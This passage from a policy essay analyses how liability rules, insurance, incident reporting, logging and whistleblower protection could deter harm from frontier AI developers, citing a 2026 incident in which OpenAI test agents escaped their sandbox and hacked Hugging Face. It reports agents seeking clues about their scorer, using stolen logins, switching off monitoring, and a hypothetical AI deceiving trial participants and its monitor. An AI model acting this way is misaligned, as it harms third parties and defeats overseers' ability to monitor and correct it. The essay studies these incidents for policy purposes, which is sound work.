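When a company can't pay the full award, making payment more likely can still strengthen deterrence, even though a larger award can't. If the developer expected to pay after one harm in three, the safeguard would save it $50 million, exactly what the safeguard costs. At any higher chance of paying, the developer would save money by adopting it.

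Ramakrishnan argues that the problem also favors negligence over strict liability. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in either of two ways. The cautious release carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage. The other carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage but earns more. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything if either disaster happens, so it has reason to choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, a jury might find the developer not liable because it chose the cautious release.

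If the developer has $500 billion, and the cautious release would raise its chance of being excused by 30 percentage points, that release is worth $1.5 billion to it (1% × 30% × $500 billion). Ramakrishnan adds that a general counsel could use this argument inside the company, telling executives that good testing is some protection against bankruptcy. The lawyer could not make this argument under strict liability.

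In the running example, too, a negligence rule that courts apply accurately gives the developer with $5 billion a stronger incentive than strict liability does. It would owe nothing once it had the safeguard, so buying it would save the full $50 million. That saving would only equal the safeguard's cost, but under strict liability the developer would save $37.5 million.

Working through another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows the limits of negligence liability. A developer with $5 billion faces a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion harm and can choose among three safety programs. A basic program costs $10 million and halves the risk to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. The table adds the cost of each program to the remaining harm or liability, assuming that a liable developer always pays what it can.

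| Safety program | Cost to society | Cost to the developer under strict liability | Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced program | Under negligence, if courts insist on the comprehensive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
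| Comprehensive | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive program. Strict liability leads the developer to choose the basic one. Negligence leads it to choose the advanced one, but only if courts accept that program as reasonable care. If they insist on the comprehensive program, the developer goes back to the basic one and accepts the risk of being held liable. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the incentive depends on how closely courts' view of reasonable care follows the reduction in risk. No liability rule that applies only after a disaster could make this developer spend $200 million, because it never has more than $100 million at stake.

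### How much frontier developers can pay

The largest developers have far more than $5 billion. Mint reports that Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it could easily pay the $8 billion award. With a one-in-four chance of paying, the ideal award would exceed those funds only for harms above about $33 billion.

That figure could be too low or too high. Anthropic's owners could also lose the value of the business, which people familiar with its stock market listing expected to be between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. While that value lasts, the company could sell shares to pay an award. But a disaster large enough to produce such an award might destroy much of the value, and other creditors would also have claims on what was left. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud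 computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel.

Smaller developers could become judgment-proof after much smaller harms. A rich developer might limit its own liability by running its riskiest tests through a subsidiary that owns very little, since courts rarely make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. A law could prevent this by making the whole corporate group liable. A company that expects a government rescue would have even less incentive to prevent harm, because it may not think even its own assets are at stake.

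### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter the largest harms, because the award would bankrupt the company or the disaster might leave no working courts to enforce it. Weil proposes making the company pay earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm that the company can pay for but that could easily have been much worse.

In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system assigned to watch it. The drug badly injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, and a court awards them $10 million in compensation.

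The jury then asks what else might have happened. The company evidently did not know that its system would deceive people, so it could not have been sure that the deception would stop at one drug trial. Suppose the jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with an average cost of $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, which the jury awards as punitive damages. Each participant receives $20 million on top of the $100,000. Other companies learn that using a system they don't understand can cost them billions even if no catastrophe happens. Weil would allow such awards without proof of malice or recklessness. State courts could make that change, and legislatures could make it sooner.

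The idea makes good use of warnings. It also gives victims a much stronger reason to sue than they have now, which might have mattered to Hugging Face. But the example omits an adjustment that the multiplier principle requires, because the company pays the $2 billion only if a smaller harm happens first and leads to a judgment. If the chance of that is one in ten, the company's expected liability for the catastrophic risk is $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm. Full deterrence would require a $20 billion award, which brings back the problem of companies that can't pay.

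The award also depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the risk. If the jury believed an expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, the punitive damages would fall to $200 million, and if it believed one who said 2%, they would rise to $20 billion. Experts on AI disagree by more than a factor of 100. Weil points out that a jury is in a better position to estimate the risk than a regulator writing rules in advance, because the system has already failed and the jury can learn from how it failed. But people who have just seen a failure tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand.

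The best evidence would often be the developer's own estimate of the danger, so under this rule a 0.2% risk estimate in an internal memo could become the basis of a $2 billion award. That would make Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages risk testing more serious. A legislature could weaken the incentive to avoid testing by fixing amounts for particular kinds of failure, such as an agent evading its monitor, so that the award did not depend on what the company had written down.

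Weil also warns that the cheapest way to prevent small harms may do nothing to prevent large ones. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on a filter that catches petty scams and crude deceptions. The filter cuts the chance of a smaller harm and a resulting judgment from 10% to 2%, but leaves the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%. The developer buys it because its expected punitive damages fall from $200 million to $40 million. The expected harm from catastrophe is still $2 billion, and there are fewer small harms to serve as warnings. The remedy would also fail if catastrophes tended to come without smaller harms first.

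Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem. Frontier developers have had plenty of warnings, since OpenAI alone counts more than 80 losses of control. It is less clear whether fixing the causes of small incidents also prevents large ones, and that probably depends on the fix. Properly isolating a test environment stops both agents that want clues about a scorer and agents that want something worse. But training a model not to deceive people in drug trials might only teach it to wait for a better opportunity, which was Weil's original worry.

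### Constitutional limits on punitive awards

Weil mentions that American courts, concerned about due process, are reluctant to allow punitive damages many times larger than the compensation. The limits, which the US Supreme Court set in three cases, are a serious obstacle.

In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor, Ira Gore, sued BMW for selling him a new car without disclosing that it had repainted the car. The jury awarded $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, which Alabama's highest court cut to $2 million. The US Supreme Court ruled that the reduced award still violated the constitutional guarantee of due process, because a company must have fair notice of how severely a state may punish it. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the harm, and the civil or criminal penalties for similar misconduct.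 Alabama's highest court then reduced the punitive damages to $50,000.

*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) set a more precise limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. An insurer had refused in bad faith to settle claims against a driver, and a Utah court approved $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The Supreme Court overturned the award. It wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process, though a higher ratio might be acceptable when especially bad conduct caused only a small financial loss. When compensation is already substantial, the limit might be one-to-one. The Court also said that a defendant's wealth cannot justify an award that is otherwise unconstitutional.

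In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), a jury had awarded a smoker's widow about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people who are not part of the case. The jury may consider their injuries only when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. The Oregon courts upheld the $79.5 million again, and the Supreme Court let it stand in 2009, so punitive damages many times larger than the compensation are sometimes upheld.

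The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in Weil's drug trial award is 200 to 1. At nine to one, the punitive damages would be $90 million, less than 5% of the expected catastrophic harm. Comparing the award with civil penalties would not support a larger amount either, since New York's law allows at most $3 million for a repeated violation. Low statutory caps can therefore limit punitive damages as well as civil penalties. A claimant against OpenAI could argue that its conduct was reprehensible, since NPR reports that after the Hugging Face attack the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

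*Williams* may be a greater obstacle than the ratio. The Court has allowed punitive damages to reflect harm that could have happened but did not, and some of its older decisions upheld high ratios on that basis. But in *Williams* it explained that this meant potential harm to the person suing. The $2 billion in Weil's example is for potential harm to everyone else. The ordinary multiplier has a similar weakness, because it increases one victim's award to account for harms to others who never sued. The $8 billion award includes only three dollars in punitive damages for each dollar of compensation, but a court could still reject it as too high for a $2 billion loss, or as a punishment for injuries to strangers.

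A legislature could do the same thing better by creating a civil penalty for exposing the public to a catastrophic risk. It could publish the amounts in advance and let the attorney general collect them. Companies would have notice, and *Williams* would matter much less because the attorney general sues for the public as a whole. Courts would still ask whether a fine was grossly disproportionate to the offense, and nobody knows how they would answer if the catastrophe never happened.

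### Requiring insurance

Another option, suggested by Weil, is to require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer can pay when the company can't. The required amount would rise with the dangerous abilities of their models, and the insurer would charge for the risk as soon as a model is in use. A developer could not release a model unless it persuaded an insurer that the model was safe enough or persuaded investors to put up the money instead.

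If the developer with $5 billion had to insure itself for $8 billion, a fair premium would be $80 million without the safeguard and $20 million with it. The safeguard would save the developer $60 million in premiums, so the developer would buy it. But the insurer has to know whether the safeguard is in place and price the policy accordingly. If it charged every developer $50 million, the safeguard would not lower the premium, and the developer would have less reason to buy it than it had without insurance, when the safeguard would have cut its expected liability by $37.5 million.

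Economists call this loss of incentive moral hazard. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh it. They can leave part of each loss with the customer, inspect customers, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them, and pay for safety research. Trout also lists cases in which insurers failed because they underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

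Trout concludes that insurers can contribute most where other pressures on a company are weakest. Catastrophes that hurt outsiders are the clearest case, because the market does little to punish companies for them and people tend to underestimate the risk of disasters they have never seen. In frontier AI, companies are also racing for market share, and founders are optimistic about their own products.

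Insurers are reluctant to cover AI harms. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in American commercial liability policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some new AI policies cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, so they would not cover an agent that escapes from a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

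In that market, a law requiring $8 billion of cover would stop a small developer from releasing its model, while a company as rich as Anthropic could set the money aside itself. Stopping the small developer might be right if its model is dangerous, but the law would also protect large companies from new competitors whose models aren't dangerous.

Trout argues for an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophes, rather than a broad one that covers routine risks and lets companies meet it however they like. The requirement would encourage the few leading developers to form one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. It would also ban pure captives, insurers owned by the single company they insure, because a developer insured by its own captive faces no outside judgment of its risks. State law complicates any plan that combines insurance with Weil's awards. California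 and New York don't let companies insure themselves against punitive damages, so the policy would cover the victims' losses but not the charge for catastrophic risk.

### The nuclear model

Nuclear power is the usual precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of an American nuclear plant must buy private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If the damage from an accident exceeds that, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute up to roughly $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. They owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide who covered the rest.

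Weil thinks this is the wrong model for AI. Regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so the public can reasonably carry the remaining risk. Nobody has rules that would make a very capable AI system safe, so Weil wants developers to face the full cost of the worst outcomes. Weil thinks capping their liability makes sense only if the purpose is to compensate victims. The opposing argument is that insurers can't cover unlimited losses, so without a cap there may be no insurance.

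How much a cap weakens deterrence depends on how much the developer can pay. A $16 billion cap doesn't weaken deterrence for a developer with $5 billion, which could never have paid more than $5 billion anyway. But the same cap would protect most of what a company with Anthropic's cash could lose. A cap that rose with a developer's assets would still give insurers a limit without excusing developers that can pay more, though insurers would cover only part of that amount for the richest companies.

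Sharing contributions can also weaken deterrence. Suppose five developers agree to split any $8 billion award equally, so that each would owe $1.6 billion. The safeguard would then save the company that bought it only $12 million, and none of them would buy it. But each purchase would save the other four a total of $48 million, so they would have good reason to insist on it. The pool therefore works only if it can inspect its members and charge or expel those that neglect safety. Competing developers may not want a shared insurer's engineers examining their unreleased models, and any agreement among them about safety standards could raise antitrust questions.

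Even a well-run pool would not cover Ramakrishnan's $200 billion harm, let alone a trillion-dollar one. As with the substandard chemical tank, the state could instead penalize the developer before any harm occurs, with a sum it can pay, if inspectors know what to look for. In the example with three safety programs, the developer with $5 billion prefers the basic program to the comprehensive one by $145 million. If the law required the comprehensive program and inspectors caught one violation in four, a penalty of just over $580 million would make the developer prefer to comply. It could pay that and stay in business, but the penalty is more than 190 times New York's maximum for a repeated violation.

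## Making it likely that harm is found and traced to the company

When only one harm in four leads to payment, deterrence requires an $8 billion award, which a developer with $5 billion can't pay. If the developer expected to pay after one harm in two, a $4 billion award would be enough, and it could pay that. The safeguard would then cut its expected liability from $80 million (4% × 50% × $4 billion) to $20 million, so the developer would spend the $50 million. Judges would probably find the smaller award easier to uphold, because its punitive part would equal the victims' $2 billion loss rather than three times that loss. Some punitive damages would still be necessary, because with compensation alone the safeguard would save the developer only $30 million.

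### Six steps from harm to payment

A developer pays only if six things happen. Someone has to notice the harm, trace it to a particular model, and connect the model's behavior to something the company chose to do. That information has to reach a victim or official who can act on it. The victim or official then has to bring a case and prove it. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

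| Step | Chance now | Share of harms remaining | Improved chance | Share of harms remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 90% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Investigators trace it to a model | 80% | 72% | 95% | 90% |
| They connect it to a company's choice | 70% | 50% | 85% | 77% |
| A victim or official learns of this | 80% | 40% | 95% | 73% |
| Someone brings a case | 75% | 30% | 80% | 58% |
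| The case succeeds | 80% | 24% | 85% | 50% |

With the first set of chances, the developer pays after 24% of harms, close to the one in four in the running example. Fixing one step would not be enough, since the developer would pay after only 35% of harms even if investigators always connected the model's behavior to a company's choice. With the improved chances, the developer pays after 50% of harms, mainly because of gains in the three steps that depend most on what the company records and discloses.

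The July 2026 attack was detected because the victim was a technology company with its own security staff. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face found the intrusion and shut it down without help. A small clinic or a school might not have noticed it. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general cited an account that the agents had also used logins they found online to enter four other services. Nobody has named those services, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them noticed. Developers miss intrusions too. Anthropic found the three intrusions by its own models only when it reviewed old tests.

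Tracing the attack was harder, because Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible. The agents used stolen credentials and worked partly from a machine on another company's network, so the evidence pointed first to that company. KQED reports that OpenAI took days to connect the attack to its own testing. The FBI might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI, but OpenAI came forward first. A developer that kept poor logs or stayed silent would have been much harder to find.

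Even when it is clear which model caused the harm, the model's independence can hide the human decisions behind it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction, the developer built a general tool, and no person chose the copying. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine the system for evidence about the people responsible. Courts would treat its goals as evidence of intent, its ability to predict consequences as evidence of foresight, and its safety design as evidence of the care someone took.

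The last of these would help in a case like July's, because it directs a court to the safeguards OpenAI switched off and the sandbox it built. The others are riskier because they could lead a court to infer OpenAI's intent from the agents' goal. That inference would be wrong here, since the agents attacked Hugging Face to find clues about their scorer.

### Why a company may prefer not to know

Claimants usually prove what a company knew from its own records. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI knew this partly because it measures what its models can do. A developer that measured less could more easily defend itself against a claim that it knew of the danger, though it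 would probably be more dangerous.

Suppose the developer in the running example can spend $2 million on a review that would find a flaw and cut the chance of the $2 billion harm from 4% to 3%. The review would prevent $20 million of expected harm. But it would also leave a memo describing the danger, and if the harm still happened, that memo would raise the claimants' chance of collecting from 25% to 40%. With an $8 billion award, the developer's expected liability would rise from $80 million to $96 million, so it would be better off financially without the review.

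This incentive has limits. A jury can treat a failure to test as carelessness, and if the review would prevent enough harm, the developer gains from it despite the memo. Here the review would save the developer money if the memo raised claimants' chance of collecting to less than 32.5%. American courts already generally stop claimants from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. Legislators could protect test results in the same way, but claimants would then lose some of their best evidence and be less likely to prove their cases.

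California's suit could discourage disclosure because its count of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI. NPR reports that the count exceeded both what OpenAI had made public and what outside researchers had found. But IBTimes UK reports that the attorney general's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, so OpenAI may not have volunteered the figure. If it didn't, the suit is a warning to companies that disclose only part of what they know, and less of a reason to stop counting such incidents.

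Bonta and OpenAI also disagree about how open the company has been. Bonta alleges that nobody knows the true extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI points to the technical and independent reports it has published. Both could be right, since a company can publish a lot about one attack and little about the others.

Publishing a model's weights can make harm even harder to trace to the developer than poor records do. The developer has no logs of what other people's copies do, and a victim may be unable to tell which model an attacker used or who had modified it. If publication cut the chance of tracing a harm to the model from 80% to 10%, the developer in the table would pay after about 3% of harms instead of 24%, and the award would have to be about $66 billion to make up the difference. Developers have other reasons to publish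 weights, and publication lets outsiders find flaws that the developer missed, but liability that depends on tracing harm also rewards developers for making harm harder to trace.

### What developers have to report

A duty to report incidents takes some of these decisions away from the company. California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, has required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services since January 2026. The law covers four kinds of incident:

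- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage in one incident, leads to harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

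The July attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the law's deception category could apply. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading is debatable, because ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, whereas the law excludes tests designed to bring out deception of the developer. Even if the test is not excluded, a prosecutor would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that their conduct demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

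California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the governor made a mistake by vetoing an earlier, broader bill and signing this one instead.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but neither was in force in July. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law, so it probably would not have covered the attack either. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois's core requirements are substantially the same as the other two states' and take effect in January 2028.

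The newer laws, in New York and Illinois, have a better reporting deadline than California's. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident, and a developer that never investigates may never discover one. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it can't wait until it is certain. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But even in New York and Illinois, the deadline doesn't start until someone at the company learns the facts.

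| State | Duties begin | Deadline for reporting | Protection for whistleblowers | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days from discovery | Employees who deal with the risk of critical incidents | Not in this law |
| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours from reasonable belief | None in this law | None |
| Illinois | January 2028 | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Ban on retaliation | Every year |

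A report may also never reach the person with the strongest reason to sue. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous, combined figures, starting in 2027. Officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law does not require anyone to tell the victim. KQED contrasts this with California's rule that a hacked company must disclose a data breach. In July, that kind of rule could have applied to Hugging Face, but no equivalent rule required the company whose agents had hacked it to publicly disclose the hack.

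Reporting incidents only to the state can still deter companies if the state acts. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, only the attorney general can seek penalties under these laws, though California also lets some employees sue over retaliation. An attorney general will probably pursue a famous attack but is less likely to have the staff to pursue 80 obscure ones. A duty to notify the affected organization would let some victims pursue those cases themselves.

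OpenAI has proposed a way to close the gap its own test exposed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, including conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would cover an attack like July's. It would also address the incentive not to look for harm, because failing to monitor would itself break the law. It would work best if officials also counted near misses as serious incidents, such as the agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI service on 5 July, before any outsider was hurt.

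AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* objects that the companies whose engineering caused the problem are now writing the response to it. This objection is a reason to check whether OpenAI's definition leaves anything out, but it doesn't make a monitoring duty a bad idea.

### Making silence more expensive than reporting

A company that has discovered a harm will compare what it would expect to pay if it reported the harm with what it would expect to pay if it kept quiet. In 1994 Kaplow and Shavell showed how the law can make reporting the better choice without weakening deterrence. A developer that keeps quiet about a $2 billion harm and has a one-in-four chance of having to pay $8 billion expects to pay $2 billion. If the law charges it slightly less than $2 billion when it reports the harm itself, it will report. Before the harm, its expected liability is still about $80 million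 without the safeguard and $20 million with it, so it still buys the safeguard.

This discount has other advantages. A developer with $5 billion can pay $2 billion, victims recover almost all of their loss, and the state saves most of the cost of an investigation. The discount also answers part of the objection from blame, because a company that confesses does not pay extra for harms that others concealed.

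The discount's effect depends on when a developer must confess to get it. If a developer could stay silent and still get the discount by confessing when investigators were about to identify it, it would expect to pay $2 billion after only one harm in four, or an average of $500 million per harm. Its expected liability without the safeguard would fall to $20 million, so it would not buy the safeguard. The US federal sentencing guidelines address this by giving a company its largest reduction only if it reports before an imminent threat of disclosure or government investigation.

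OpenAI's announcement on 21 July would be a difficult case under that rule, because Hugging Face had already reported the attack but could not say who was behind it. A law could give partial credit in such cases, based on how close investigators were to finding out who was responsible. Refusing all credit once a victim has called the police would remove a company's reason to come forward when its information is most useful.

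A discount also has to reflect how likely the developer thinks it is to get caught. If it puts that chance at one in ten, it expects silence to cost $800 million, and an offer of $2 billion will not persuade it to come forward. Cutting the offer below $800 million would leave victims uncompensated and weaken deterrence.

A separate penalty for concealing incidents could solve this problem, but it would have to be very large. Suppose a developer faces an award of $2 billion with no discount, and reporting raises its chance of paying from one in four to three in four. Reporting then costs it an extra $1 billion on average. If the state discovers one concealed incident in four, the penalty must exceed $4 billion. The maximum penalty is $3 million in New York and $1 million in California, both less than a thousandth of that. With penalties this low, developers are likely to report incidents that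 would not lead to lawsuits and to conceal some of those that would.

Penalties for not reporting a harm are easier to justify by blame than the multiplier is, because a company that knowingly hides a harm has done wrong on purpose, whether or not it was careless before. The Constitution doesn't prevent the government from requiring companies to report, since American companies, unlike their employees, have no privilege against self-incrimination. California's law doesn't give a discount to companies that report themselves, though it lets a court adjust the penalty to the severity of the violation.

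### Logs, and what courts should make of missing ones

METR's investigators could reconstruct the July attack because OpenAI still had the agents' messages and written reasoning. On 4 August, a group of 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve everything relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), but such a demand can only protect records that still exist. California's law requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the full versions for five years, but it does not require them to keep logs of what their agents did.

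A logging rule would improve several steps. Hugging Face could have given the police the times and addresses of the attack, and each developer could have compared them with its own records. The comparison would have cost little and might have identified OpenAI within hours. But the agents must not be able to tamper with the logging. The Associated Press reports that, in early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. Logs of customers' conversations are also private, so a rule that required every log to be kept for years would expose a great many people to find a few harms. The best place to start is with tests like July's, because they involve no customers.

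Courts could enforce the rule by presuming fault when a company lacks the records it should have kept. Now, when a party to a federal lawsuit loses electronic evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable to that party only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. A company that never created the record is in an even better position.

In the earlier example of the $2 million review, a presumption might raise the claimants' chance of collecting to 50% if the developer had no record of a review. A developer that skipped the review would then face $160 million in expected liability. With the review, it would face $96 million, so the review would now save it $62 million after its cost. The main danger is that companies would fill their records with reassuring assessments that were written for court and that no engineer had relied on. A small developer without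 a compliance department might also lose cases because of its paperwork, which would be tolerable if it only had to pay compensation but not if it were convicted.

### Employees who speak up

Some of the people best placed to report a concealed danger work for the company. California's law bars developers from retaliating against employees who report certain dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority over the employee. An employee who shows that the report contributed to their dismissal wins unless the company proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its contents with officers and directors at least every three months.

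*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people the protection covers. It applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, and the information they report must point to a violation of the law or to a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer alarmed by OpenAI's test on 27 June would have had to decide whether runaway hacking agents might cause more than 50 serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Other California law gives broader protection to employees who report illegal conduct, but much of the worrying conduct at an AI company is legal.

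New York's final law dropped the whistleblower protections and outside audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois's ban, as Levi and colleagues describe it, also covers contracts and policies that prevent disclosure. Such rules could matter in practice, since NPR reports that California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

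Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade an employee to report harm if they have valuable shares in the company and a career in a small industry. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30% of the money collected to people whose information leads to large penalties. At the same rates, a reward based on California's maximum penalty would be at most $300,000 per violation, which would not persuade many senior researchers to risk their careers. Rewards also give an employee a reason to wait until a problem becomes serious. A legislature could discourage waiting by paying more for early reports, including reports of near misses.

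### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can look for problems without waiting for someone to come forward. In Illinois, large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit and give the state the full version on request. The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, but developers write their own frameworks, so a developer that promised little about its test environments could pass easily.

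An evaluator who works at the company all year can see more than an annual auditor. AI Central reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to having such evaluators. In October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish but can't veto their findings. This gives METR a stronger position than it had at OpenAI after the July attack, when OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry. But Anthropic agreed to the arrangement voluntarily and could end it. A company facing an expensive lawsuit would have a reason to do so, especially if claimants could use the evaluators' notes as evidence.

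The law could require companies to give evaluators access and make the evaluators answer to a regulator. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, supports something close to this. Companies would design their own safety practices, and public bodies would check the companies' claims about those practices. The paper also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

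Evaluators could also help estimate how many incidents no one has found, which courts need to know if they are going to multiply an award. They could use the method biologists use to count fish in a lake, which is to catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. Suppose a developer's own list has 80 losses of control, and evaluators who have not seen the list find 20, of which 16 are on it. This suggests that the developer has caught about 80% of incidents, so the true total is about 100. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for anyone to find, for example because agents have learned to switch off the monitoring that both the developer and the evaluators rely on.

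## Shortening the time to a sanction while keeping the procedure fair

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that the developer pays the award immediately after the harm. In that case, the prospect of paying $8 billion makes the $50 million safeguard worth $60 million to the developer. Now suppose the developer discounts future costs by 15% a year, because it could earn about that much by investing the money in its own growth. The safeguard is then worth about $52 million to it ($60 million divided by 1.15) if it expects to pay one year after the harm, but only about $26 million if it expects to pay after six years. The developer stops buying the safeguard once the expected wait is longer than about 16 months.

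Some AI companies may be less patient than that. At a discount rate of 30% a year, which isn't absurd for a business whose sales are multiplying, a one-year wait cuts the value to $46 million, and the developer skips the safeguard.

If a court added interest of 15% a year, compounded from the date of the harm, the developer would gain nothing by paying later. Real courts add much less. A California jury may add interest to the compensation in an injury case, normally at 7% a year without compounding, but not to punitive damages. In the example, $6 billion of the $8 billion is punitive. Six years of interest on the other $2 billion comes to $840 million, which raises the value of the safeguard from about $26 million to less than $29 million. After a judgment, a losing company in California generally owes interest of 10% a year on the whole amount, so it gains less from a slow appeal than from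 a slow trial.

If the award came after six years, courts would have to raise it above $15.4 billion to make the developer buy the safeguard, and a developer with $5 billion could not pay that. Delay also causes problems that a larger award can't fix. Engineers leave, logs disappear, and competitors go on testing in the same way because they have not yet seen anyone penalized for it. A penalty imposed in 2032 for a test in July 2026 would concern models that nobody used anymore.

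### The record since July 2026

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, eight days after it ended. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, 2026) describes the first joint response, a demand for information by 15 states. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and, according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*, promised to favor transparency "even when significance is uncertain". On 25 September it paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. OpenAI took these steps voluntarily, before any court order.

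Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June. On 28 September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the motion describes OpenAI's own calls for regulation as a request to "tie them to the mast". The next day, a public interest law nonprofit sued in a California state court over the July attack. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, reports the nonprofit's claim that OpenAI had known its agents were out of control.

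California served a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November, 118 days after the disclosure. The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about its safety and letting its agents enter other organizations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a large number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. A court deciding a negligence claim would make a similar comparison, but a nuisance claim lets the state act against a continuing danger without waiting for an injured person to sue.

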